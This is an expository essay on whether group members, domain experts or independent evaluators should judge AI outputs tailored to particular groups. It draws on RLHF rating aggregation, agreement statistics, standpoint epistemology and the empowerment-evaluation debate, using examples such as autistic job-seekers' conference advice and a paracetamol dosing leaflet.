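# Should members or outsiders judge whether AI outputs serve a group well?

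## The question and the possible judges

Group-tailored output is text, images or advice that an AI system fits to a particular group of people, either because its makers designed it to or because the user named the group. Examples include a health leaflet in a regional dialect, a picture of a religious festival and a set of tips for autistic job-seekers. Companies and researchers ask people to rate samples of such output, partly to find out whether a system is good enough to use and partly to train later systems. People disagree about who should do the rating. The candidates are members of the group, called in-group raters in the research literature; domain experts, such as physicians or job coaches, who are trained in the subject; and external evaluators, who belong neither to the group nor to the maker of the system. Anyone who does not belong to the group, expert or not, is an outsider,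 or out-group rater.

An exchange in *It’s the only thing I can trust* (Jang, Moharana and colleagues, 2024), a study of autistic workers, shows why the choice of judge matters. The researchers told a chatbot running on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, that they were about to go to a conference and wanted to form connections. It gave ten tips, including smiling, keeping an open posture, striking up conversations and joining group discussions. The researchers then added that they were autistic and found much of this difficult. The chatbot gave ten different tips, including reading up on the speakers beforehand, choosing smaller sessions, wearing a pin or shirt that shows an interest, bringing a friend who can make introductions, taking regular breaks and, last, being open about one's autism if that feels comfortable.

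Suppose an autistic software tester reads the second list and rates it highly. Nothing in it tells her to smile or join a crowd, the steps are concrete, and she wishes someone had told her about the breaks years ago. A job coach marks the same list down because of its final tip, which concerns disclosing autism at work. Some of her clients have told colleagues about their autism and suffered for it, and Jang and colleagues call the tip highly questionable because earlier research found disclosure at work perilous. An independent evaluator compares the two lists and accepts the second, but fails the system because an autistic user gets the more suitable advice only after telling a commercial product about a disability. An autistic user who doesn't disclose it is still advised to smile and join group discussions.

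These imaginary judges asked different questions, and none of them misread anything. The tester asked whether the advice suits her, the coach asked what tends to happen to people who follow it, and the evaluator asked how the system treats autistic users in general, including those who never say they are autistic. Talking to each other would resolve some of their disagreement, since the tester may not know how often disclosure goes badly, and the coach may not know that this tester already tells everyone and prefers it that way. But some disagreement would probably remain, because they mean different things by advice that serves autistic workers well.

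### What "serving a group well" can mean

"Serving a group well" has at least three meanings. The first is satisfaction, meaning that members like, trust or approve of the output. The second is that the output advances members' interests by making their lives go better, whether or not they notice this when they rate it. The third is that the output wrongs nobody outside the group, and in particular no third party, meaning someone it affects who is neither a user nor a member.

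Philosophers of AI have long distinguished what satisfies people from what serves their interests. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that people have preferences for things that harm them, and treats the preferences shown in behaviour as a very weak proxy for something like happiness or autonomy. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that preferences can be misinformed or adaptive. Adaptive preferences are those that people have adjusted to fit circumstances they cannot change. A worker who has never had a helpful supervisor, for example, may be delighted with mediocre advice. Conversely, a patient may resent a blunt leaflet about survival odds but make better decisions because of it.

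Satisfaction still matters. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference is informative about those things even though it should not itself be the target of alignment. On that view, the tester's high rating is evidence about her interests, though how good that evidence is remains an open question.

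People can also disagree about what the interests are. Many autistic people mask at work, meaning they hide autistic traits to pass as non-autistic. A coach may give most weight to keeping the job, while the tester may give more weight to not having to hide. The coach's knowledge of what happens to people who disclose is relevant to this choice but doesn't settle it, because the two could agree on every likely consequence and still rank the outcomes differently.

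*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* holds that a user's power to direct an AI system must have limits when third parties would bear the effects, whether or not they use the system. For example, a small congregation's AI-written recruitment leaflet might repeat a false rumour about a neighbouring congregation. Members might love the leaflet, and it might bring in the new families they need. Some might object to the rumour, but polling them would not reliably reveal the wrong done to the other congregation.

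### Membership and expertise

People often frame the dispute as members against experts, as if nobody could be both. Membership and expertise are two independent properties, and a judge can have either, both or neither. Take a system that produces animated sign language for a news site:

| | Trained in the subject | No training in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| **Member** | A Deaf linguist who studies sign language | A Deaf viewer who signs every day |
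| **Outsider** | A hearing linguist who studies sign language | A hearing viewer who has never learned to sign |

A Deaf viewer can tell at once whether the signing is legible and whether it looks ridiculous, but may not be able to name the fault. A hearing linguist can name it, but may approve a grammatical sentence that no Deaf person would ever sign. A Deaf linguist can both recognize bad signing and explain what is wrong with it. However, Deaf linguists are scarce, and years of study may have moved their taste away from that of other Deaf viewers. A hearing viewer cannot judge the signing but can still notice that a translated news item defames somebody.

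Membership and expertise are both matters of degree. Among the eleven autistic workers whom Jang and colleagues recruited, one had interned in mental-health counselling and another had taught psychology. Both properties also depend on the item being judged. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of ratings of social media posts, counts a rater as in-group when she identifies with the group that a post targets. A Muslim woman is therefore in-group for posts about Muslims or women, but an outsider for posts about Jewish people, unless she is also Jewish. Independence from the product's maker is a separate property. A Deaf linguist on the maker's payroll has both membership and expertise, but still has a reason to rate the product favourably.

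Membership and expertise also give a judgement weight in different ways. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes raters who provide evidence, who count because of what they say and how well they know the matter, from raters who have authority, who count because of who they are. Training can make a rater's evidence better. Membership can too, since members may know things that outsiders do not, but it may also give them some claim to decide matters that concern them, even where they know nothing extra. Coyne doubts that a lone rater has such authority and ties it to random or representative selection. If that is right, the single tester gives evidence about the advice, while a representative panel of autistic workers might have some authority to decide.

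Raters can also do a third job, which Coyne calls extension, by applying the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at. Members can easily end up in this role. If a company hires autistic raters, trains them on its house guidelines and drops those who disagree with its staff, the data will reflect the company's opinion even though the raters are autistic.

### From ratings to verdicts

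Who should judge depends partly on how the question to raters is worded. A rater asked whether most people would find an output offensive is estimating public opinion, while one asked whether the system should be able to produce it is doing something closer to voting. Both examples come from Coyne.

The simplest rating is a single score. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a scale from 1, for an answer that is incorrect or unhelpful, to 5, for one that is correct, clear and notably helpful. To turn scores into a yes or a no, someone has to choose a cutoff. Suvarna and colleagues asked raters how toxic each post would be to the group it targets, from 1 to 5, and counted scores above 3 as toxic. Near the cutoff, a one-point change by one rater can change the result. If three raters each give a post a 3, the average is 3 and the post is not counted as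 toxic, but if one of them gives it a 4 instead, the average rises to 3.33 and it is.

Developers more often collect pairwise comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers and picks the better one. Raters tend to agree more on comparisons than on scores, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), because the task is easier. But the chosen answer is only better than the other one shown, and Lambert notes that both may be wrong. Some interfaces let raters record how strongly they prefer one answer, but developers commonly reduce this to A or B before training. A member who rejects answer B as humiliating then has the same effect on training as an outsider who rejects it as slightly wordy.

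A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with a weight on each. For the conference advice, it might award 5 points for a way of meeting people that does not depend on group conversation and 3 for steps a reader could follow without further explanation, and deduct 2 for recommending disclosure without mentioning the risks. The second list would score 6 out of 8. If the tester had drafted the rubric alone, they might have left out the deduction, and any rater who applied the criteria faithfully would have given the same list 8 out of 8. Much of the judging therefore happens when the rubric is written, before anyone reads an answer. Lambert describes training set-ups in which a language model writes the criteria for each prompt and a model also does the scoring, which leaves members and experts with little influence unless they have a say in the criteria.

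Two simple ways to combine several people's ratings of the same item are a majority vote, which yields one verdict, and a percentage, which keeps the split. Coyne argues that the right choice depends on what the raters are judging. For a matter of fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, the classic argument for the majority goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet. If three judges each have a 70 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78 per cent. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority is right about 35 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single judge. Outsiders who share a blind spot can be neither accurate nor independent, since they are likely to be wrong about the same items. For a matter of community standards, such as whether a phrase is offensive, the split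 is what one wants to know, and a majority vote discards it. If two members on a panel of ten object and eight outsiders do not, the recorded verdict is "not offensive".

These choices matter beyond the items that people rate, because developers use the ratings to train models. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters compare answers, the developers combine the comparisons, and from the results they build a reward model, a program that assigns a score to any possible answer. They then adjust the language model so that it more often produces answers with high scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, names the Bradley–Terry model as the most common basis for the reward model. If the two answers have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

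P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose answer A contains the tip about disclosure and answer B does not. If autistic raters choose A in 80 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference in reward is ln(80/20), or about 1.39 in favour of A. If job coaches choose A in only 30 of 100, the difference is ln(30/70), or about −0.85, so training favours B. If the two panels are pooled in equal numbers, A wins 55 per cent of the time, for a difference of 0.20. The resulting model is close to indifferent about disclosure, although each panel had a clear preference. Because the reward model also scores answers that no rater has seen, the preference it learns will affect advice to people outside the panels.

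*Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that preference labels are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are. Raters work under instructions, in a cultural context and often in a hurry, and they may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Yet developers must treat some set of labels as correct, both to train a model and to test it. Suvarna and colleagues use the in-group scores for both. A model that had learned outsiders' judgements perfectly would lose marks on their test wherever outsiders and members differ.

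### Krippendorff's alpha and the F1 score

Two statistics come up constantly in research on raters. Krippendorff's alpha measures how far raters agree once one allows for chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the level that chance would produce, and negative when raters disagree more than chance would lead one to expect. The formula is

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, works through a small case with two raters and ten items:

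- Meg answers yes on items 2 and 9, and Owen on items 1, 2, 3 and 6, so they agree on six items out of ten.
- D_o is 4/10, D_e is 168/380, and alpha is 0.095.

The expected figure is the chance that two answers drawn at random from all twenty, six yes and fourteen no, would differ, which is 44 per cent. Meg and Owen differ 40 per cent of the time, so their agreement on six items is barely better than chance. As a rule of thumb, social scientists rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.8.

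That convention assumes that the raters are all trying to find one correct answer. Coyne considers alpha inappropriate when raters are meant to represent the range of views in a population, because they shouldn't be expected to agree. A low alpha may come from careless raters or from a mixed panel in which members agree with members and outsiders with outsiders, and alpha alone can't show which. A high alpha among outsiders also doesn't show that they are right about the group.

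The F1 score applies where a judge, human or machine, has to pick out certain items, such as harmful answers, and someone else's list serves as the key. scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.f1_score*, a reference page for a widely used programming library, gives the formula as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts correct detections, FP false alarms and FN misses. The best value is 1 and the worst is 0. For example:

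- Members mark 10 of 100 answers as harmful; an outsider flags 12, of which 6 are on the members' list.
- TP is 6, FP is 6, FN is 4, and F1 is 12/22, or about 0.55.

The outsider and the members gave the same verdict on 90 of the 100 answers, but the outsider's F1 was 0.55. An outsider who flagged nothing would also match the members on 90 answers, and would have an F1 of 0. F1 is therefore more informative than the agreement rate when harmful answers are rare.

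F1 is still 0.55 if the outsider's list becomes the key and the members are tested against it, because the false alarms and misses trade places. The score measures how closely the two lists match, so the choice of which one is the key has to be justified on other grounds.

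## The case for letting members judge

When researchers at Google tested how easily people could push a language model into hate speech and stereotypes, they had members of the insulted groups rate the conversations, much as they had medical professionals rate conversations about medicine. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) argues that members' ratings are more reliable because lived experience is a form of expertise, and more legitimate because affected communities should arguably have priority in judging offence against themselves. People often add a third reason, that members will not accept a verdict they had no part in. Any of these reasons could be wrong without undermining the other two.

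### What people learn by using a thing

The argument from knowledge is at least as old as Aristotle's *Politics*, which the website Classical Wisdom reproduces in English. Aristotle considers the objection that ordinary citizens shouldn't judge officials because only a physician can tell whether another physician has treated a patient properly, and the same ought to hold for every skill. He replies that people can judge the products of some skills without having the skill. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook.

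The American philosopher John Dewey made a similar point in the 1920s about shoes. The wearer knows best that a shoe pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. Dewey added that experts who become a separate class lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve. For group-tailored output, the argument runs as follows:

1. People who use a thing find out how well it serves them.
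2. Members are the people who use output fitted to their group.
3. Members are therefore better placed than outsiders to judge how well it serves them.

*MonitrLLM* (2026) offers some support for letting members judge. It describes a system that lets communities evaluate language models on their own tasks. In a pilot, the information that community members added about their conversations led to findings that the transcripts alone could not have produced. This is plausible, because an outsider reading a transcript may see a courteous, accurate answer and be unable to tell that the user found it useless and asked a colleague instead.

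The first premise holds for only some properties of a thing. A householder soon notices a draught but can live with asbestos for decades without knowing it. Aristotle limited his claim to some skills, and medicine is not among his examples. Someone reading a health leaflet in her own dialect can tell whether the dialect is right and whether she understood the leaflet, but probably not whether the dose is correct.

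The second premise is weaker than it looks, because members often rate outputs they haven't used. The autistic tester who rates the conference tips, for example, hasn't been to the conference. She still knows a good deal about what suits her, so her rating is worth having, but it is a prediction, and Aristotle's argument was about people who had already used what they were judging. Companies could get closer to that by asking members again after they had followed the advice.

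Aristotle also argues that people judge better in groups. Each ordinary person judges imperfectly alone, he thinks, but different people notice different parts of a poem, and together they take in the whole. This supports using a panel of members more than relying on a single member.

### What people learn from being at a disadvantage

Members of a group learn about its circumstances by living in them. Standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers developed from the 1970s onwards, holds that people at a disadvantage can also learn things about society that those above them miss. Wylie (2003) calls this the inversion thesis in *Why Standpoint Matters*, because the people others tend to dismiss as uninformed turn out to be better informed.

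Wylie's main example is Blanche, a Black domestic worker for a rich white family in North Carolina and the heroine of a murder mystery by Barbara Neely. Her employers think so little of her intelligence that they talk freely in front of her. She also learns about them by cleaning up their messes and taking out their rubbish, and she checks what she learns against what other domestic workers know. Her living depends on understanding her employers, so she becomes good at it, while they have no need to understand her. In the end she understands the murder better than the family or the police.

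An autistic worker may be in a similar position. She has had to learn how non-autistic colleagues interpret her face and silences, but few of them have had to learn how she interprets theirs. She may recognize a tip about keeping an open posture as advice to mask her autistic traits, where an outsider sees ordinary courtesy.

This argument covers fewer groups than Aristotle's. Members of a country's majority church use the leaflets written for them, but they haven't had to study anyone more powerful to get by. It also covers fewer subjects. Wylie's own counterexample is the factory workers in Mexico's border districts, who know intimately how managers squeeze work out of them but may not know enough about international capital to explain why the factory came from West Virginia or where it will go next.

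Researchers who treat members' ratings as the correct ones need to argue that members know better or that the decision belongs to them, even if they leave that argument unstated. Suvarna and colleagues, for example, report significant differences between members' and outsiders' ratings of toxicity and conclude that members' ratings should be the gold standard. But the differences show only that the two groups cannot both be right, not whose ratings should be the standard.

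### Whether membership is enough

According to Wylie, everyone in the debate over standpoint theory agrees that a viable version must reject the idea that insight comes automatically with membership. She distinguishes a social location, which people have, from a standpoint, which they achieve by thinking critically about how their location shapes what they know. *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood* (Toole, 2023) compares this process to medical training. A patient and a doctor can read the same file describing a racing heart and flushed face, but only the doctor will infer high blood pressure. Members get their equivalent of training from consciousness-raising, in which people meet, compare experiences, notice patterns and find words for them.

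Carmita Wood, an administrator at Cornell University, left her job after eight years because a senior scientist kept molesting her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she could not describe what had happened and wrote that her reasons were personal, and the office turned her down. *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* (Vanello, 2025) uses her case to explain how the concept of sexual harassment arose when women compared experiences that none of them could name alone. If someone had asked Wood at the time to rate an AI-written guide to office conduct, she might have felt uneasy about it without being able to say what it left out.

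If the theorists are right, recruiting raters by demographic group alone should not be enough, and one experiment points that way. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 104 people in the United States and Canada rate the harmfulness of ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender on a five-point scale. Half had direct experience of the topic, such as having migrated. The researchers had written the posts so that readers with that experience would plausibly understand them differently, yet the two halves' ratings did not differ detectably (p = .61).

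Reflection did raise harm ratings. Before rating anything, 60 of the participants read a short scene, such as a town hall meeting about housing for migrants, and discussed their own connection to it with a chatbot for about five turns. The system then gave them a short first-person account of what they had said. Their harm ratings averaged 3.12, compared with 2.78 among participants who had no such conversation. The effect was larger for people without the relevant experience than for those with it.

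I would not put much weight on the null result by itself, because each person rated only ten posts, and seven of the 52 people recruited as lacking the experience reported having it. A higher harm rating is also not necessarily more accurate. Participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, but Munir and colleagues point out that agreement among raters fell after the conversations (Krippendorff's alpha went from 0.111 to 0.066), which would be unlikely if everyone had picked up the same hint. The fall also suggests that a private chat with a machine is a poor substitute for consciousness-raising, which is supposed to produce a shared understanding.

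Members' judgment can still have some value when they haven't reflected on their membership. Wylie describes the archaeologists, mostly women, who introduced questions about gender into their field around 1990. Nearly half of those at the first conference on the subject disavowed any connection with feminism. Being women in a very masculine discipline seems to have been enough for some of them to notice what their colleagues had overlooked.

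### Whether outsiders can learn the same things

Outsiders may also be able to do the work that insight takes. The philosopher Lidal Dror argues that they can in "Is There an Epistemic Advantage to Being Oppressed?", an argument Vanello sets out in order to answer. Dror imagines Jane, a white expert on the Black civil rights movement who knows every fact, moral as well as descriptive, about the oppression of Black people in the United States. Jane does not know what it feels like to be a Black woman facing discrimination, but Dror finds it implausible that she therefore understands less about how racism operates. Oppression consists largely in how people are treated, for instance unequally, and an outsider can in principle learn to recognize that treatment, spot its subtler forms and reason well about it.

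Dror has a political motive as well as a philosophical one. If outsiders can learn these things, they are to blame when they don't. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, has the same worry about well-meaning people who say that their privilege prevents them from understanding others' oppression. That conclusion follows from two premises, that only marginalized people can achieve the relevant standpoint and that people without it face strong limits on what they can know. Tilton rejects the first premise, as did Sandra Harding, a leading standpoint theorist, and holds that men can achieve feminist standpoints if they put in the effort. A company that leaves every question about autistic users to autistic raters could likewise have a staff that never learns anything about autism.

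Vanello replies that Jane does lack something. People who have been wronged have to fit what happened into their understanding of their own lives, and the pain of doing so is part of what makes the event a wrong. This is why a historian's information cannot simply replace a Holocaust survivor's testimony. Vanello grants that outsiders can acquire all the abilities on Dror's list and does not claim that victims are better judges overall. So the reply gives more support for having members explain their judgements or draft a rubric than for expecting their scores on a five-point scale to be more accurate.

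Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, argues that even philosophers, whose job is to be critical, should defer to marginalized people's moral testimony about their experiences of marginalization, and should enter discussion with them from a position of trust. An evaluator who took this approach would not dismiss a member's judgment that an output is demeaning just because the member gave no reason for it. The blog post *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* argues only that there are epistemic reasons to seek out evidence from oppressed people, and leaves open whether moral reasons could justify something closer to full deference.

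I find a practical answer to Dror more persuasive than the philosophical ones. Jane knows everything, whereas an outsider who rates posts for an hourly wage may never have thought about the group before. Toole says people have an advantage on a question when they are more likely to be right because they have more evidence or handle it better. Many members meet that test now, whatever outsiders could eventually learn. Tilton agrees that a woman in a philosophy department will probably report its sexism more accurately than a man will. The practical answer doesn't cover outsiders with years of study, however, and a good job coach may be closer to Jane than to the hourly rater.

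Dror concedes that some claims are true because of how people feel, and that those who are hurt have an advantage in knowing that they are. In a rating task, an outsider can hardly correct a Hindu rater who sincerely says, "This picture of our festival insults me." The claim "Telling your manager you are autistic is safe" is different because its truth depends on what managers do.

Most questions to raters fall in between, because they ask about the group. A member knows her own reaction directly but has to estimate everyone else's. Being a member may improve the estimate only a little. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) used the combined ratings of online community members as the standard for how distressed a post's author was. The odds that an individual member agreed with the community's combined rating were 1.18 times the odds for an outsider. If outsiders agreed 60 per cent of the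 time, for example, members would agree about 64 per cent of the time. The members also read the posts in context and the outsiders did not, so membership alone may account for only part of the difference.

### The right to decide

According to the argument from authority, members are entitled to judge how well an AI system's outputs serve their group, whether or not they know more than anyone else. Its premises are that people are entitled to decide matters that mainly concern themselves, and that how an AI system describes and advises a group mainly concerns the group's members. Those who judge the outputs help to decide how the system will behave, so judging is part of that decision. Similarly, a patient of sound mind may refuse an operation that would probably save her life. Her refusal settles what the surgeon may do, even though it has no bearing on whether the operation would have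 worked.

The first premise comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may interfere with an adult's conduct only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. The disability movement expressed a related idea in the slogan "nothing about us without us", and the 2006 United Nations convention on disability rights requires governments to consult disabled people, through their organizations, on decisions that concern them. *MonitrLLM* extends the idea to AI. It objects that users have little influence over which questions evaluators ask and what counts as success, and proposes that communities define success for themselves.

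The argument's conclusion goes further than the slogan. "Without us" rules out a panel with no disabled people, but it allows a panel of disabled people and job coaches.

A right to decide doesn't make the decision correct. If a panel of patients approves a leaflet with the wrong dose, the dose is still wrong. Defenders can accept this, as Mill did, and answer that the objection doesn't apply to questions with no independent fact to get wrong. How much an autistic worker should risk to stop masking is such a question, or close to it, and the worker is the one who has to live with the answer. Mill also thought that ordinary people know far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can, so he expected those with the right to decide to choose fairly well on the whole.

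A harder problem is that Mill was writing about individuals. When ten autistic raters approve the tip about disclosure, they are deciding what advice thousands of other autistic people will see. If a user disagrees with them, they have still made the choice for her, and *On Liberty* warns at length against majorities that do this. One answer is Coyne's requirement of random or representative selection. This is harder to meet than it sounds, because the members whom companies can easily reach may be unusual. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, for instance, distinguishes elite from non-elite members of oppressed groups. Another answer, closer to Mill, is to leave less to the panel and let each user choose, for example by asking whether she wants advice about disclosure at all.

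Members may also sit on the panel without having a real say. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on how people label data for AI, describes workers in insecure jobs who give the answers they think the client wants, because honest disagreement could cost them money. Such ratings carry little authority and are poor evidence of what the members think.

### Whether members will accept the verdict

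The argument from trust is that members should take part in judging even if outsiders would reach the same conclusion. People tend to reject verdicts that others reach about them in their absence, and a verdict that an output serves a group well is of little use if the group ignores it. In politics, Aristotle feared that poor citizens would govern foolishly, but also that a state which shut them out would be full of enemies. He suggested letting them elect officials and call those officials to account, but not hold the highest offices themselves. Dewey remarked that if the masses are as ignorant and unstable as advocates of rule by experts believe, they are even less likely to submit to such rule quietly.

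Some groups have particular reason to distrust outsiders' judgment. In 1880 an international congress of educators in Milan, nearly all of them hearing, resolved that schools should teach deaf children through speech rather than sign. Schools in many countries then dropped signing, and the congress's successor rejected the resolutions only in 2010. A Deaf association that knows this history may reasonably want more than a hearing linguist's word that an animated signer is good enough, even if the linguist is right.

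However, the premise about rejection is too strong as a general claim. People ride in lifts and take licensed medicines without taking part in the inspections, and many would rather leave that work to somebody competent. Evidence is needed on how far members' acceptance of an AI product depends on who evaluated it, and ratings of harm like those Weidinger and colleagues collected cannot provide it. Acceptance also does not require members to do all the judging. They might be content with a seat on the panel or the power to reopen a decision.

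Trust can also be misplaced. Patients may follow a leaflet more readily when a patients' association has endorsed it, and if the leaflet gives the wrong dose, the endorsement will lead more of them to take it.

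## The case for domain experts and for external evaluators

A patients' association that endorses a leaflet with the wrong dose has probably made an honest mistake. Consulting more patients might not have prevented it, but someone who knew the right dose could have. The case for domain experts therefore rests on their knowledge, and the case for external evaluators on their independence, which gives them less reason to want a particular verdict. A paediatrician employed by the company behind the leaflet knows the doses but has a reason to approve it. An outside auditor with no medical training has no such reason but cannot check the doses.

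### Mistakes that users cannot see

Suppose an AI system writes a leaflet in a regional dialect for parents of feverish children. At 15 milligrams per kilogram, a child who weighs 12 kilograms needs 180 milligrams of paracetamol per dose. That is 7.5 millilitres of a syrup with 120 milligrams in every 5 millilitres. Pharmacies also sell a stronger syrup, with 250 milligrams in every 5 millilitres, and 7.5 millilitres of that contains 375 milligrams, slightly more than twice the correct dose. If the leaflet gives the weaker syrup's volume for the stronger one, it will read well and few parents will spot the error.

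They may not discover it by following the leaflet either, because most fevers pass anyway and a parent may well conclude that the advice worked. Economists call something a credence good when buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. Aristotle's house and Dewey's shoe are mostly not credence goods, since people can usually judge a house or a shoe by using it.

The argument from checkability runs as follows:

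1. People often ask for help because they lack some piece of knowledge.
2. They often need the same knowledge to tell whether the answer is right.
3. People who need the help are therefore often badly placed to judge it, and someone who has the knowledge should do so.

Translations are especially hard for the people who need them to check. A tenant who asks for a translation of her lease can't compare it with the original, because she can't read the original. A fluent version that drops one "not" will look better to her than a clumsy but accurate one. Legal advice can be just as hard to check. Someone who reads that she has 30 days to appeal a decision, when she has 14, may learn of the mistake only when the office rejects her appeal.

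The second premise fails when an answer is easier to check than to find. For example, an autistic worker who asks for a quiet café near the conference can visit the suggested one and hear whether it is quiet. The argument is also not a reason to prefer outsiders, because some members have the skills to check. A nurse who speaks the dialect can check both the dose and the wording, and a bilingual tenant can check the lease.

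In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed experts in nutrition and mathematics teaching, along with lay people who had sought help in those fields. Each participant wrote criteria for judging a language model's answers in three scenarios, first from the prompt alone and then after reading the answer. Experts wrote criteria about facts, often before seeing any answer, to prevent misconceptions and give the user lasting value. Lay users cared more about whether an answer was usable and well presented. After reading the answers, experts responded to errors and lay users to gaps, and both groups' criteria shifted towards features already in the answers.

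That drift matters for safety because a dietitian who decides in advance that an answer must mention kidney disease will notice if it doesn't, while someone who starts by reading a well-written answer is more likely to judge only what it says. Lay readers do trust wrong medical answers, but the interviews do not show how many mistakes lay users miss.

### Professional norms

Experts bring their profession's norms as well as its knowledge, and they may not distinguish the two. Until 1973, the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. A psychiatrist rating advice for gay men in 1970 could have failed an answer for telling the reader that nothing was wrong with him. A panel of gay men would have been right to overrule that verdict, even though they had no psychiatric training.

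Autistic people have raised a similar complaint. In 1987 the psychologist Ivar Lovaas reported on an intensive behavioural treatment and cited as a sign of success that school staff could not tell some of the treated children from their classmates. Many autistic adults would describe the same result as successful masking. An expert who adopted Lovaas's standard would mark the conference advice down for suggesting regular breaks, and learning more about autism would not necessarily change the mark.

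The norms that domain experts apply can be fairly innocent. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks with a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. Consultants from the university's teaching centre helped write the rubric and reviewed the chatbot's answers. They knew a great deal about teaching, but they also worked for the centre whose approach the chatbot was meant to pass on. A lecturer with 300 students and no assistants might have no use for an answer that a consultant would call good practice.

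One reply is to ask experts narrower questions. A paediatrician can say whether the dose is right without saying whether the leaflet is respectful. This works well for doses and deadlines, but less well for phrases such as "a healthy weight" or "appropriate behaviour at work", which mix facts with norms. Another reply is that an expert's norms may reflect knowledge. The job coach's caution about disclosure could be a professional habit or could be based on what happened to forty clients, and the obvious way to find out is to ask her for her reasons.

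Relying on experts also requires choosing which ones. Physicians and specialists in health equity have rated the same medical answers differently, and clinicians disagree among themselves. The experts whom Szymanski and colleagues observed at the university grew tired of repetitive tasks, found it hard to write criteria for a technology they knew little about, and worried about what would happen to their knowledge once it was in the training data. The team made up for the missing expert input with artificially expanded data, the developers' own judgement and scores from a language model. A company that did the same could truthfully advertise that experts had helped to evaluate its product, even though they had seen only a small part of its output.

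### Independence

People who stand to gain from a verdict have a reason to reach it, even if they don't notice its influence. Both members and experts can have such a stake. A Deaf association that has spent two years helping to design an animated signer will not want to hear that the signing is illegible, and a job coach may lose clients to a chatbot that gives good advice about work. An external evaluator may understand the signing less well than the association and the advice less well than the coach, but has no such stake.

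The company that makes a product often chooses and pays the external evaluator. An experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, suggests how much this matters. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat a sample of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

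The economists changed several things at once, so the main result does not show how much each change contributed. It does suggest that belonging to another organization is not enough to make an evaluator independent. An AI evaluator that hopes the company it is evaluating will provide access to its next model is in a similar position to the auditors under the old system.

### The dispute over empowerment evaluation

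People who evaluate schools, clinics and charities have argued about evaluators' independence for decades. In 1993 David Fetterman, then president of the American Evaluation Association, made "empowerment evaluation" the theme of its annual conference. BetterEvaluation's *Empowerment evaluation* describes the approach as giving groups the tools and knowledge to monitor and evaluate their own performance. In Fetterman's usual procedure, the people involved in a programme first agree on its mission. They list its main activities, vote on which matter most, rate each from 1 to 10 and explain their ratings to one another. Finally they set goals and decide what evidence would show progress. The professional evaluator acts as a coach. Wikipedia's article *Empowerment evaluation* cites a South Carolina school district that used the approach while providing every student with a computer.

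Daniel Stufflebeam, an evaluation theorist, replied in 1994 with an article whose subtitle began "Where the Future of Evaluation Should Not Go". He feared that administrators would pay for friendly evaluations and use the word "empowerment" to cover up bad work. Michael Scriven, another theorist, objected that people are biased about their own programmes and that evaluators reduce bias by keeping their distance. He also thought that Fetterman paid too much attention to a programme's staff and too little to the people it exists to serve.

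*Celebrating the 21st anniversary of empowerment evaluation with our critical friends* (2017) quotes an early concession by Fetterman: "Colleagues who fear that we are giving evaluation away are right." On *The Debate*, a page of his website that puts the critics' words beside his replies, he compares evaluation to reading, writing and arithmetic. He thinks everyone should be able to do some of it, with professionals still needed for harder work. He also attributes Stufflebeam's fears to distance and a lack of information. If he is right, distance can cause bias as well as reduce it. He has also argued that participants are often harder on a programme than outsiders are, because they want it to work.

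This last point is plausible for some participants and much less so for others. A parent wants the school's reading scheme to work, while the teacher who designed it also wants people to think that it works. Similarly, members who rate a chatbot are usually its consumers, while the company's staff are grading their own work. Scriven's objection therefore applies most strongly to evaluation inside the company. It applies to members when they helped to build the system, as the Deaf association did, or when the company employs them.

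The two sides later moved closer together, and by 2017 they disagreed less about whether participants should judge than about how strongly others should challenge them. According to the Wikipedia article, Fetterman and Scriven agreed that internal and external evaluation are both valuable and that evaluators should focus on the consumer. Even Lee Sechrest, who called the approach "frankly ideological", granted that readers of Fetterman's book would see more clearly why recipients should take part. In *Empowerment evaluation 21 years later* (2017), Scriven found much to admire and signed off as "a critical friend". But he still wanted to involve an external team, or a friend or enemy of the programme, and called for "antagonistic meta-evaluation", in which someone looks for faults in the evaluation itself. *Celebratory reflections appreciations clarifications and comments* (2017), the reply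 from the empowerment side, welcomed the praise and described both camps as committed to the same standards of quality.

### One standard for every group

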